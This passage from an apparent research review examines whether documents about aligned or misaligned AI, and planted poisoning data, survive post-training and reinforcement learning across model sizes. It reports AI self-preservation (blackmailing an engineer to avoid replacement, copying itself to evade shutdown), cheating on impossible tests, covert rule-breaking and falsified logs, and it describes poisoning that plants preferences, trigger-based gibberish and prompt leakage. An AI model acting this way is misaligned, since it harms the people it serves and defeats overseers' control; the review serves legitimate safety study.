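Post-training slightly increased misaligned choices in the model trained on aligned documents, from 9.2% to 13.2% without a system prompt. The standard model improved by 9.8 points over the same stages, and the filtered model barely changed. About 30% of the reduction in the gap between the standard model and the one trained on aligned documents therefore came from the safer model getting worse.

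Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety data and the test cover different behavior. The post-training examples teach a model to refuse requests for dangerous information, abusive text or copyrighted material, while the test scenarios measure whether the AI itself deceives its developers, seeks power or evades control. Learning to refuse requests for abusive text may do little to stop a model from copying itself to an outside server when it faces a shutdown. Training on millions of conversations about other subjects could also erase some of what the model had learned from the documents, a process known as catastrophic forgetting.

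If this explanation is right, the retention figures overstate how well the effects of pretraining survive post-training, because the post-training here barely addressed the behaviour in question. A company worried about deception or power-seeking would presumably train against it directly, and the gap between the models might then shrink much further.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports one such result for a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers midtrained the model on documents about a written set of principles, then fine-tuned it on examples of conduct that followed those principles. They then tested whether it would take harmful actions as a company's email agent when it learned that it might be replaced. With few fine-tuning examples, the midtrained model was much safer than one without midtraining. The model without midtraining caught up when the researchers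 used up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. But both models' rates of harmful action were then close to zero, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

### Why misaligned documents seemed to help

The model trained on stories of misbehaving AI finished post-training safer than the standard model. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the standard model. With the longer prompt, the difference grew to 12.6 points. Li, Chen and colleagues had found that a model trained on more toxic forum posts was easier to train out of toxic behaviour, and Tice and colleagues think this may be the same effect.

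The order of training matters to this result, because misaligned documents did lasting harm when they came late. One version of the model received them only in midtraining, and another received them in a short extra stage afterwards. As base models, these chose the misaligned action 67.2% and 73.5% of the time. After post-training, the rates fell to 44.6% and 45.7%, still about 10 points worse than the standard model, and roughly 40% of the harm remained in both.

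The entanglement account could fit both outcomes. Long exposure might give a model a distinct internal representation of AI misbehaviour that post-training can suppress, while late exposure might change the model's behaviour without creating one. The researchers did not test this by examining the models' internal representations.

A second complication arose before post-training. The model with misaligned documents from the start began making substantially fewer misaligned choices within the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up and offer no explanation. Since they trained only one such model, the apparent benefit could be an accident of that run.

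### Early and late documents

The aligned documents also worked when the researchers added them late. The midtraining version received about 500 million tokens of them, spread through the 50-billion-token stage and making up 1% of its data. For the version with an extra stage, they trained the finished standard base model on another billion tokens, half of them aligned documents and half repeated midtraining data.

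| When the model saw aligned documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The version with the extra stage was almost as safe as the version that saw the documents throughout, with about an eleventh of the synthetic text. It averaged 47% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 45% for the version that saw the documents throughout and 49% for the standard version.

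Documents added late had a larger effect on the base model, but post-training removed more of that effect. Without a system prompt, retention was 61% when the documents were included throughout, 45% with the extra stage and 28% with midtraining only. The extra-stage version had a low final rate because it started at 0.9%, not because it retained more of the effect. Measured by retention alone, it ranks well below the version with documents throughout, although a user would hardly notice a difference between the two.

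The researchers conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding documents towards the end of base-model training. Their results support this clearly for the concentrated extra stage, but less so for midtraining. Without a system prompt, the midtraining version kept only about half the advantage of the version with documents throughout (10.7 points against 21.7). Both late versions saw the same amount of synthetic text, so the most likely reasons for the difference between them are that the extra stage came last and that documents made up half of its data. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the proportion of safety text mattered more than its absolute amount.

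### A request for a simpler baseline

When the researchers posted a draft for comment, one reader asked whether the timing of the documents mattered or only their content. To test this, the reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same number and kind of aligned documents, then running the usual post-training, followed by more fine-tuning. The reader gave a 50% probability that the benefits would last about as well as in the draft's models. The reader also suggested that much of the effect might have come from how closely the documents matched the test questions.

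The researchers replied that they hoped to run such experiments in the following months. They also gave a practical reason for putting the documents early, which is that further fine-tuning often damages a model's abilities, so developers may want to keep the last steps of training for capabilities. A model that enters post-training with good tendencies may also be less likely to pick up bad goals at the start and then pretend to be aligned to protect them.

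The version with the extra stage, which appears in the finished paper, comes close to the requested baseline. It started from an ordinary base model and, after instruction tuning and DPO, did nearly as well as the model that had seen the documents throughout. This evidence suggests that the reader was largely right about timing.

The concern about content also has some support. The researchers tried two other kinds of positive text in midtraining: public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Models trained on either kind did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the documents written around the test scenarios, even though the rewritten fiction contained more tokens. Replying to the reader, the researchers attributed this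 to density, estimating that the special-token stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of good conduct. Density and closeness to the test go together in these data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Timing may matter more for side effects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, compared synthetic documents trained into a base model with the same documents trained into a finished assistant. To avoid repeating post-training, they calculated how the documents had changed the base model's parameters and added that change to the assistant's parameters, a method they call grafting:

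grafted model = assistant + (base model after documents − base model)

After grafting, Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, assigned an average probability of 98% to the invented companies and products in the documents being real, compared with 95% after direct training. Direct training also made the models worse at telling fact from fiction outside the documents. They gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% for the original assistant. The directly trained models also had less decisive preferences between pairs of items.

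These documents described odd habits such as self-promotion, not good conduct, so the results apply only loosely to documents about well-behaved AI. As a check on grafting, Nutter and colleagues midtrained one model and then instruction-tuned it, which is the ordinary order. They report that grafting came closer to that model's behaviour than direct training did. But grafting is still a poor way to measure how much of an intervention post-training would erase, because no post-training acts on the change that the documents made.

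### More training on harmless data

The gap that Maini and colleagues found returned after they fine-tuned their models on school mathematics. Tice and colleagues ran a much longer test of the same kind, fine-tuning their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems at the learning rate they had used for instruction tuning.

Throughout this training, each model generally kept the level of misalignment it had at the end of post-training, rather than drifting back towards its base rate. The model with misaligned documents is the most informative case. Its rate had fallen by 24 points during post-training, so it had plenty of room to rise again if post-training had only masked its earlier behaviour. The model with aligned documents also kept its remaining advantage.

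The researchers reported the opposite in their first draft. After about 120 million tokens of similar training, the standard model and the one with misaligned documents appeared to return to their base rates, while the filtered model and the one with aligned documents stayed safe or improved. They took this as a sign of elasticity, a tendency to revert to pretraining, which earlier work had found to be stronger in larger models. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the test with about six times as much text and a slightly different mixture. They then added a note to the draft saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

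It is unclear why fine-tuning undid refusals in one experiment but not these choices in the other. The amount of fine-tuning cannot explain the difference, because the choices survived 728 million tokens, far more than the set of school math problems that undid the refusals. The novelty of the data might explain it. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in both midtraining and instruction tuning, and the Python problems came from the same family of post-training data, so the models perhaps had little left to learn from either. Maini and colleagues' standard model still had most of its school mathematics to learn, so fine-tuning had to change it more. Refusing a request may also depend on shallower training than choosing between two written options does.

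Harmful fine-tuning did overcome the difference between the models. After the researchers fine-tuned them on subtly bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all four misbehaved on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. No version of the pretraining data consistently prevented it. After training on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

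### Reinforcement learning and the comparison across sizes

Tice and colleagues left out the last stage of the Olmo 3 recipe, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This may be the most important omission for current models, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating or only appearing to succeed, and so create new bad behaviour. Geodesic Research, the non-profit group in Cambridge, England, that carried out the study, has since made that stage its main subject. In announcing its plans, it described alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training. It has also moved from full pretraining to midtraining, so it can start from existing base models with up to 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same kind of documents, used before reinforcement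 learning.

Each model also comes from a single training run. The error bars measure only variation across question wordings, so they don't show how much the results would have changed with a second seed. The 35.5-point gap between the standard model and the one with aligned documents is probably too large to be due to chance, especially as both late versions also show large gaps. The 4.1-point gap that remained for filtering could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that each model cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, so repeating the main pair would have cost around $70,000.

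The standard model may also have been an unusually weak baseline. The researchers gave the same questions to Olmo 3 7B, a more capable model of about the same size, trained without added documents about good behaviour. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for their own model trained with aligned documents and far below the standard model's 34.9%. Olmo 3 7B solves 86% of the problems in GSM8K, compared with 35% for the standard model, and its post-training includes reinforcement learning. If ordinary models choose misaligned actions less often as they become more capable, the gap in a larger pair could close because the standard model improved, even if post-training erased nothing from the safer one.

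Comparing these results with those at 1.7 billion parameters doesn't show whether larger models converge more or less, because the direction depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, the smaller pair kept 6% of its gap through instruction tuning, and the larger pair kept 61% to 81% through instruction tuning and DPO, which would mean that larger models converge less. In log-odds, the smaller pair kept its whole gap and the larger pair kept 61% to 77%, which would mean that larger models converge more. The two experiments also differ in the behaviour they measured, the aim of their safety training and the length of pretraining relative to model size, and any of these differences could outweigh an effect of size.

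## A planted preference in five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters

The clearest published case of larger models keeping less of a pretrained trait after post-training concerns a preference between companies, not safety. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes on web text with a small share of added passages that favoured one company over a competitor (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). After the same instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the largest about 14%.

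### How the experiment worked

The researchers used three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They trained each model on 40 of the questions and answers for a single pair and kept the other 20 for testing.

The added passages made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. In most experiments, the passages were dialogues labeled "User" and "Assistant". At 0.1%, the researchers also tried "Q" and "A", and passages with no labels. They trained 75 models with planted text to cover every combination, plus a standard model at each size.

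The five models had 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest and 52 billion for the largest. Graf and colleagues then instruction-tuned the models on the safety and chat portions of the Olmo 3 data, with two passes and the same learning rate at every size. This data contained none of the planted passages. They did not use preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

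The researchers measured the preference by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two answers to the same question, identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model preferred the answer that favoured the planted company, so 50% means no overall preference. The gap is the score of the model trained on the planted text minus that of the standard model.

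### Retention at each size

The results below are averages over the three pairs of companies, with planted text in the "User" and "Assistant" format at the 0.1% share.

| Parameters | Gap before tuning | Gap after tuning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
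| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Before tuning, the planted text had about the same effect at every size, raising the score from 52–55% in the standard models to 71–74%. The differences in retention therefore arose almost entirely during tuning.

These results are also not a floor effect, because the scores stayed between 51% and 74%, far from either end of the scale. In this range, retention is nearly the same whether it is calculated in percentage points or log-odds. On the log-odds scale, it was 37% at 65 million parameters and 13% at 1.3 billion.

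The smaller shares and the other two formats show the same broad decline.

| Format and share of planted text | 65M | 150M | 260M | 709M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "User" and "Assistant", 0.1% | 40% | 28% | 25% | 4% | 14% |
| "User" and "Assistant", 0.01% | 58% | 33% | 19% | 15% | 18% |
| "User" and "Assistant", 0.001% | 60% | 66% | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| "Q" and "A", 0.1% | 45% | 24% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
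| No labels, 0.1% | 51% | 40% | 10% | 1% | −2% |

In every row, the smallest model retained at least 40% and the two largest retained at most 21%. Retention fell with each increase in model size only in the last two rows. In the other three, the 1.3-billion-parameter model retained more than the 709-million-parameter model. At the 0.001% share, retention stayed between 60% and 66% for the three smallest models, then dropped abruptly for the two largest.

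At the 0.001% share, retention fell mainly because the larger models started with a bigger gap, 11.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters against 3.0 at 65 million. The gaps left after tuning showed no clear decline with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 1.8, 3.1, 4.2, 1.5 and 2.3 points. The 60% retention for the smallest model is also very uncertain because its starting gap was so small.

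Each score comes from 60 test questions, 20 for each pair of companies, and Graf and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs. If each question were scored yes or no, a score of 55% would have a standard error of about 6 points, more than most of the gaps that remained after tuning. The true error is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and the published scores are too finely spaced to be counts out of 60. Still, the difference between 4% and 14% could easily be chance. The overall decline is less likely to be chance because it appears in all five rows, although the rows share the same standard models and so some of the same errors.

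### Other things that changed with size

The larger models also had more pretraining, and all the models received the same tuning. Graf and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so the effect of each on retention must be inferred.

Because the share of planted text was fixed, the largest model was trained on 20 times as much of it as the smallest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that whether a model picks up a behaviour depends on the absolute number of planted examples rather than their percentage, though it did not test whether such behaviours survive realistic post-training. If more exposure also makes a preference more durable, the larger models should have retained more of it, and the difference in exposure would have hidden part of the decline rather than caused it.

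Differences in the amount of planted text do not seem to explain why larger models retained less of the gap. This is a rough check, based on published results for pairs of models that saw nearly the same amount. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.1% share and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% each saw between 2.6 and 2.9 million planted tokens. Their gaps before tuning were similar, at 18.6 and 17.6 points, but the smaller model retained 40% of its gap and the larger 15%. With a tenth as much planted text for each, they retained 58% and 14%. In two similar comparisons, the 150-million-parameter model retained 28% against 18% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 33% against 21%.

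Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes abilities more fragile. If the same is true of preferences, and if total tokens matter more than tokens per parameter, the larger models' preferences would instead have been easier to disturb, because those models were trained on more tokens. But every model here had about 40 tokens per parameter, so none had unusually long pretraining for its size.

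Using the same amount of tuning for every model probably made the decline smaller than it would otherwise have been. The smallest model had one twentieth of the largest model's pretraining, so tuning was a much larger share of its total training and should have changed it more.

The fixed learning rate is the most serious concern, because it could have produced the decline on its own. Developers often use lower rates for larger models, as they did in the DPO settings for OLMo 2 and Olmo Hybrid. A rate that suits a 65-million-parameter model may be high for one with 1.3 billion parameters, in which case tuning would overwrite more of what the larger model learned in pretraining. Repeating the tuning at two or three learning rates would test this without new pretraining.

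Graf and colleagues also changed the test format between the two measurements. They tested each base model in the same format as its planted text, but tested the tuned models in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from the new format. They report no results for the tuned models in the original format, and they did not fine-tune the models further to see whether the preference returned, so it is unclear whether the larger models lost the preference or only stopped showing it in conversations.

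### From a brand preference to safety

Post-training affects a preference for Citroën differently from a safer disposition. Nothing in the tuning data in Graf and colleagues' experiment was meant to make the models fair to Renault, so the preference faded as a side effect of learning to chat. The treated and untreated models became alike because the treated model lost what it had learned. Safety training usually pushes a standard model and a safety-pretrained one in the same direction, so those two could become alike because the standard model becomes safer too.

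The measure also doesn't directly test the answers a model writes. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to the pro-Boeing sentence than to the pro-Airbus one and still write a balanced answer when a user asks. Comparing probabilities is a good way to detect a weak preference in a very small model, which could hardly write a coherent comparison. But a gap of 2.6 points in this score can't be converted into a number of biased answers, let alone harmful ones.

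Experiments on safety at similar or larger sizes do not show the same collapse. *Beyond Safe Data* found that early safety verdicts helped at every size up to 4 billion parameters when the tuning examples also contained verdicts. Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose training text included documents about well-behaved AI, kept most of its advantage. If the decline Graf and colleagues found applied to every trait and continued beyond 1.3 billion parameters, almost none of that advantage should have remained. Tice and colleagues' documents made up about 1% of the training text, ten times the largest share Graf and colleagues planted, and were far more varied than Graf and colleagues' 40 short passages.

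Even among models of one size, how much of a difference survives post-training can depend heavily on the kind of trait. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured a very different trait, the statistical evidence that a model has trained on a particular document. It put a treated OLMo 2 model and a control through the same instruction tuning, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. The raw difference between them fell to 70% of its original size after instruction tuning, recovered to 90% after DPO, and was still about 90% at the end. Measuring only after the first stage of post-training can therefore give the wrong impression of the final result.

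Small models may also be a poor guide because some traits do not appear in them. Some midtraining effects, for example, were absent in a 4-billion-parameter model, three times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. But small models take little compute to train. A pretraining run at 1.3 billion parameters took about nine hours on four servers, or roughly 290 processor-hours if each server held the usual eight H100s. Pretraining safety pairs at the same five sizes would take far less compute than a single run by Tice and colleagues, and would directly test whether safety behaves like a brand preference.

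### Why tuning might change larger models more

The decline may occur because larger models learn more from each example, so the same conversations change their behaviour more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models consistently needed fewer examples and less computation in reinforcement learning on mathematics, although the advantage shrank with each increase in size. If instruction tuning works similarly, retention should fall quickly with size among small models and more slowly among large ones.

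When two of Graf and colleagues' models saw similar amounts of planted text, the larger one did not consistently show the bigger gap before tuning. In principle, larger models should learn more from the planted passages and so start with a stronger preference. But a fixed amount of planted text is a smaller part of a larger model's training data, which may have cancelled out any advantage in learning.

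Research on sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with someone, offers further evidence that tuning has different effects at different sizes. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a true answer and a plausible false one. They selected questions that a model answered correctly, then added pressure, such as an expert's endorsement of the false answer or a user who claimed to be very sure of it.

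They describe a model's initial preference for the truth by its truth margin:

*S*₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

Pressure changes the margin by Δ*S*, which is usually negative. The model switches to the false answer when pressure lowers the margin by more than its starting value *S*₀, or when −Δ*S* > *S*₀. A model can therefore resist pressure either because it was more certain at the start or because the pressure moves it less.

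Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones switched less often. The rank correlation between size and switching was −0.70 or stronger at every level of initial certainty. Among base models, the switching rate was not significantly related to size. In 17 of 23 matched pairs of a base model and its tuned version, the tuned version resisted switching better. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The benefit of tuning was statistically clear only above 7 billion parameters.

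This fits the idea that tuning changes larger models more, but the base models already showed part of the improvement. The larger base model in a family had a higher truth margin under pressure in 81% of comparisons, although its switching rate barely differed. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median margin rose by 2.9 log-odds units in base models and 7.7 in tuned ones. De Marez and colleagues conclude that tuning turns gains that base models already make with size into better behaviour, which would mean that tuning builds on pretraining instead of replacing it.

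Above 7 billion parameters, the evidence that the effect grows with model size is mixed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's preferred answer led the alternatives before anyone challenged it. This lead stayed between 2 and 5 log-odds units in base models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and post-training multiplied it at every size. The lead was smaller in a base model with 70 billion parameters than in a post-trained one with 8 billion. Post-training therefore mattered more than size, but its effect was also strong in the smallest models compared.

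Comparisons of released models have a further weakness, because companies change their training recipes over time and between sizes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared how well base and post-trained models predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Post-training made the predictions worse across families and sizes. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the average effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This trend reflects newer recipes, but it could look like an effect of size in any sample where the larger models are also newer.

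Tuning can change two models a lot without making them more alike. Instruction tuning reduced the odds of a harmful answer by a similar factor in both of Maini and colleagues' models, so the ratio between their odds stayed about the same. Two models converge only if tuning also makes the result depend less on where each one started.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from 30 models, including several that different developers had tuned from the same base model. They showed each checkpoint a verdict on a moral question as if it were the checkpoint's own answer, then had a user object. After post-training, models yielded only moderately more or less on average, but the questions they yielded on had largely changed. After accounting for how a base model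 answered without pressure, Huang and Cai found that using its pattern of yielding to predict the finished model's pattern reduced the remaining error by a median of only 3%.

Instruction tuning seems to be an important part of this rewriting. When developers skipped it and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, the base model's pattern removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. Huang and Cai caution that training data, methods and duration change along with model size across their sample, so they cannot tell whether the rewriting is more complete in larger models.

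### Habits that belong to the chat format

A second possible explanation is that larger models are better at learning different behavior for different contexts. A large model could learn to answer in a neutral, assistant-like way whenever it sees the chat template, and otherwise continue text much as its base model did. A small model might learn a simpler habit that applies in every context. The larger model would then appear to lose a planted preference completely in conversation but still show it in plain text, meaning that post-training had masked the difference.

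Graf and colleagues' results for three formats weakly suggest that larger models may distinguish more sharply between conversations and other text. At 65 and 150 million parameters, passages with no labels left the strongest preference after tuning. At 1.3 billion, none of that preference remained, while the two formats that resemble a dialogue still retained 11% and 14%. However, the differences are only 2 or 3 points, well within the likely error.

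Researchers can test the idea by removing the chat template from a tuned model. *As a Language Model* (2026) describes this as a way to separate what a model has stored in its parameters from what depends on the format. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) tried it on 14 models by asking for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows, so tuning had made the variety rare in the chat format without removing it.

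Other effects of tuning persist without the template, though how strongly they depend on it varies with the model family and the behaviour. Yao and colleagues found that tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families answered about as firmly in plain text as in chat, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Mistral models were clearly firmer in chat. Binz and colleagues found that the loss of human-like behaviour held across prompt formats.

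Yao and colleagues also report one habit, discounting an unreliable source, that tuning added more strongly to larger models in chat. They told models that a stranger who is nearly always wrong had suggested an answer, and compared the effect with that of mentioning the answer without a source. No base model clearly discounted the stranger's suggestion. In the chat template, the discount was only 0.2 log-odds units in the tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but 3.6 to 4.3 in those with 14 to 72 billion. It did not grow steadily between 14 and 72 billion parameters, and it was only 0.7 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

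Both explanations predict that larger models will look more alike after tuning. If larger models learn more from each example, the planted preference should stay gone, but if they have only learned a separate way of behaving in chat, it should reappear in plain text or after further training. There are also arguments that larger models hold on to their pretraining more firmly.

### Planted behaviours in models up to 7 billion parameters

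An earlier experiment with larger models found no general decline with size in how well planted behaviour survived post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters and planted four kinds of behaviour in separate models. They then put all the models through instruction tuning and DPO, both with safety data.

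Three of the four kinds of planted behaviour survived post-training. Some models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when given a particular cue. Others repeated the private instructions in their prompt. A third group, which had learned to prefer one product over another or to believe false claims, still favoured the planted side more often than standard models did. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from this part of the study, so the two experiments tested nearly the same trait.

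Compliance with harmful requests was the only planted behaviour that did not measurably survive post-training. It was also the only one that the safety data directly opposed, which suggests that what post-training targets matters more than how much of it is done. It is unclear whether post-training cleanly erased the behaviour, though, because models planted with it often gave incoherent answers to the cue. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only 5% of the usual OLMo pretraining, may have been too weak to give harmful answers that made sense.

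Only the tendency to repeat private instructions clearly grew with size. For the other behaviours, including the preferences, the researchers saw no pattern that size could explain. They did not measure the base models systematically, so their results are not enough to calculate retention. A preference of similar strength across sizes after tuning could mean that retention was constant, or that larger models started with a stronger preference and kept a smaller share of it.

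Even so, the preference remained visible at 7 billion parameters after two stages of post-training, while Graf and colleagues' largest models had nearly lost it after one. The length of pretraining may partly explain this. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, or 166 per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. If long pretraining makes preferences more fragile, the larger models in this design would be more likely to keep them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used the same number of pretraining tokens at every size. They planted a behaviour that appears only in response to a cue, and found that it survived instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

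Behaviours that depend on a cue may be harder for post-training to change, because ordinary tuning data never contain the cue and so don't train the model to respond to it differently, whereas a general tendency to refuse or comply comes up in every batch of safety examples. The failed attempt to plant harmful compliance is therefore the closest of these cases to a safety difference from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent trace of that compliance in their safety measurements at any of the five sizes.

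## Two laboratory tests with reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues stopped before reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether their model's better behaviour would last through it. Researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic have since each midtrained a model on documents about well-behaved AI, continued into reinforcement learning and compared the result with a model that had skipped the documents. In OpenAI's test, the documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions but made no consistent difference in conversations or tool use. In Anthropic's test, the models trained on the documents continued to behave better than the comparison models throughout reinforcement learning.

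### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI described their experiment in March 2026. They used a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI has not published its number of parameters. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers and learns to do this well largely through reinforcement learning.

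The researchers made three versions of the model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which an AI behaves well, and another on 230,000 in which an AI behaves badly. Each set contained about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. One of the documents about good behaviour outlines a film in which an AI called Astra checks code written by another AI and chooses honesty over deception. The researchers did not give the third version, the baseline, this training.

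All three versions then went through instruction tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or obscured the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and competitive programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain any differences in safety.

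| Tests | Aligned documents compared with misaligned ones | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, article questions | Aligned clearly better | Baseline in between |
| Multiple choice, textbook questions | Aligned better, by less | Baseline in between |
| Chat, seven tests | Similar on five, one exception in each direction | Both at or above the baseline |
| Work with tools | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

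The models answered the same multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used, but now reasoned before choosing. On these questions, the documents still had an effect after reinforcement learning, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. During reinforcement learning, scores for the baseline and the version with aligned documents stayed level or fell a little. The score for the version with misaligned documents rose and then fell.

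The gap may have shrunk partly because the scores were close to the maximum. OpenAI cites about 60% aligned choices for the original models trained with misaligned documents and 75% for those trained with aligned ones, which is close to what Tice and colleagues found when they added the documents only in midtraining. All three OpenAI models scored much higher than that, so a smaller gap in percentage points doesn't show that reinforcement learning erased more of the effect.

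OpenAI's own summary is more negative than these results. It describes the effects of the misaligned documents as tending to disappear after reasoning training, but the three versions still differed in the expected order on the questions closest to the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeats this interpretation in its review of earlier work. Someone who read only that sentence would expect no difference on any test.

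### Conversations and work with tools

The seven chat tests were less like the documents. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another used anonymized real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw deceptive replies. Each model rewrote the last turn, and a second model checked the first model's chain of thought for signs of deception. The other tests included harmful advice, the removal of safety checks and 150 questions about the model's own goals.

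On five of the seven tests, the version trained on stories of misbehaving AI did about as well as the version trained on stories of well-behaved AI. The version trained on good behaviour did better on a blackmail test, in which the model learns that someone plans to replace it. The version trained on misbehaviour did better on OpenAI's Alignment Generalization Benchmark, which presents difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health and law, and grades answers for qualities such as concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's choices. The researchers trained only one model of each version, so either difference could be due to chance.

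Both versions with documents scored at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests, and substantially better on the blackmail test and the generalisation benchmark. Bad examples produced much of the same benefit as good ones. Without the version that had bad examples, the researchers would still have found a safety gap that lasted through reinforcement learning, and might have credited it to the good examples. They suggest that either kind of document makes AI safety more prominent for the model, which may help it learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. They connect this to Li, Chen and colleagues' results with toxic forum posts.

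For the tests with tools, OpenAI used part of a suite that measures covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. It also set coding problems with impossible requirements, such as running faster than any program can, so a model that passed the checks must have cheated. The version with aligned documents scored best of the three on tests of colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, and worst on a test that involved verifying long documents. Averaged over all the tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

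Reinforcement learning may have erased an effect on these tasks, or there may never have been one. A base model can hardly carry out a long task with tools, so the gap before post-training is unknown and retention cannot be calculated. Complete erasure is less likely given the multiple-choice results, where a clear difference remained after the same reinforcement learning. The documents may instead have taught the models something too narrow to affect how they work with tools.

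Reinforcement learning also changed all three models' scores more than the documents did. Scores improved on every chat test except blackmail as training went on, even though it rewarded only correct answers. Such a shift can hide small differences between models. On the blackmail test, where scores did not improve, the model trained on aligned documents still did better than the one trained on misaligned documents.

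OpenAI describes the results as preliminary and says the effect may have been weak because there was too little text, the documents were of the wrong kind, or midtraining came too late. It also suggests that documents about AI safety may teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it. Higher scores would then partly reflect better recognition of tests, and the model might behave worse in ordinary use.

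These results don't show that larger models lose more of what they learned in pretraining. OpenAI tested only one model size. Its experiment also used a different kind of post-training and mostly different tests from Tice and colleagues, and it added the documents only after pretraining. Adding them late could by itself weaken the effect, since at 6.9 billion parameters post-training removed more of the benefit when the documents came late.

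The lack of safety training also limits the results. Companies rarely release a model without it, and it could either close or widen any remaining gap between a standard model and a safety-pretrained one. OpenAI's experiment isolates how training for ability changes the effect of the documents, but it omits the part of post-training most likely to make the two models alike.

### Anthropic's documents about its constitution

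In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model reads a firm's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, investigates where this behaviour came from and which kinds of training would remove it.

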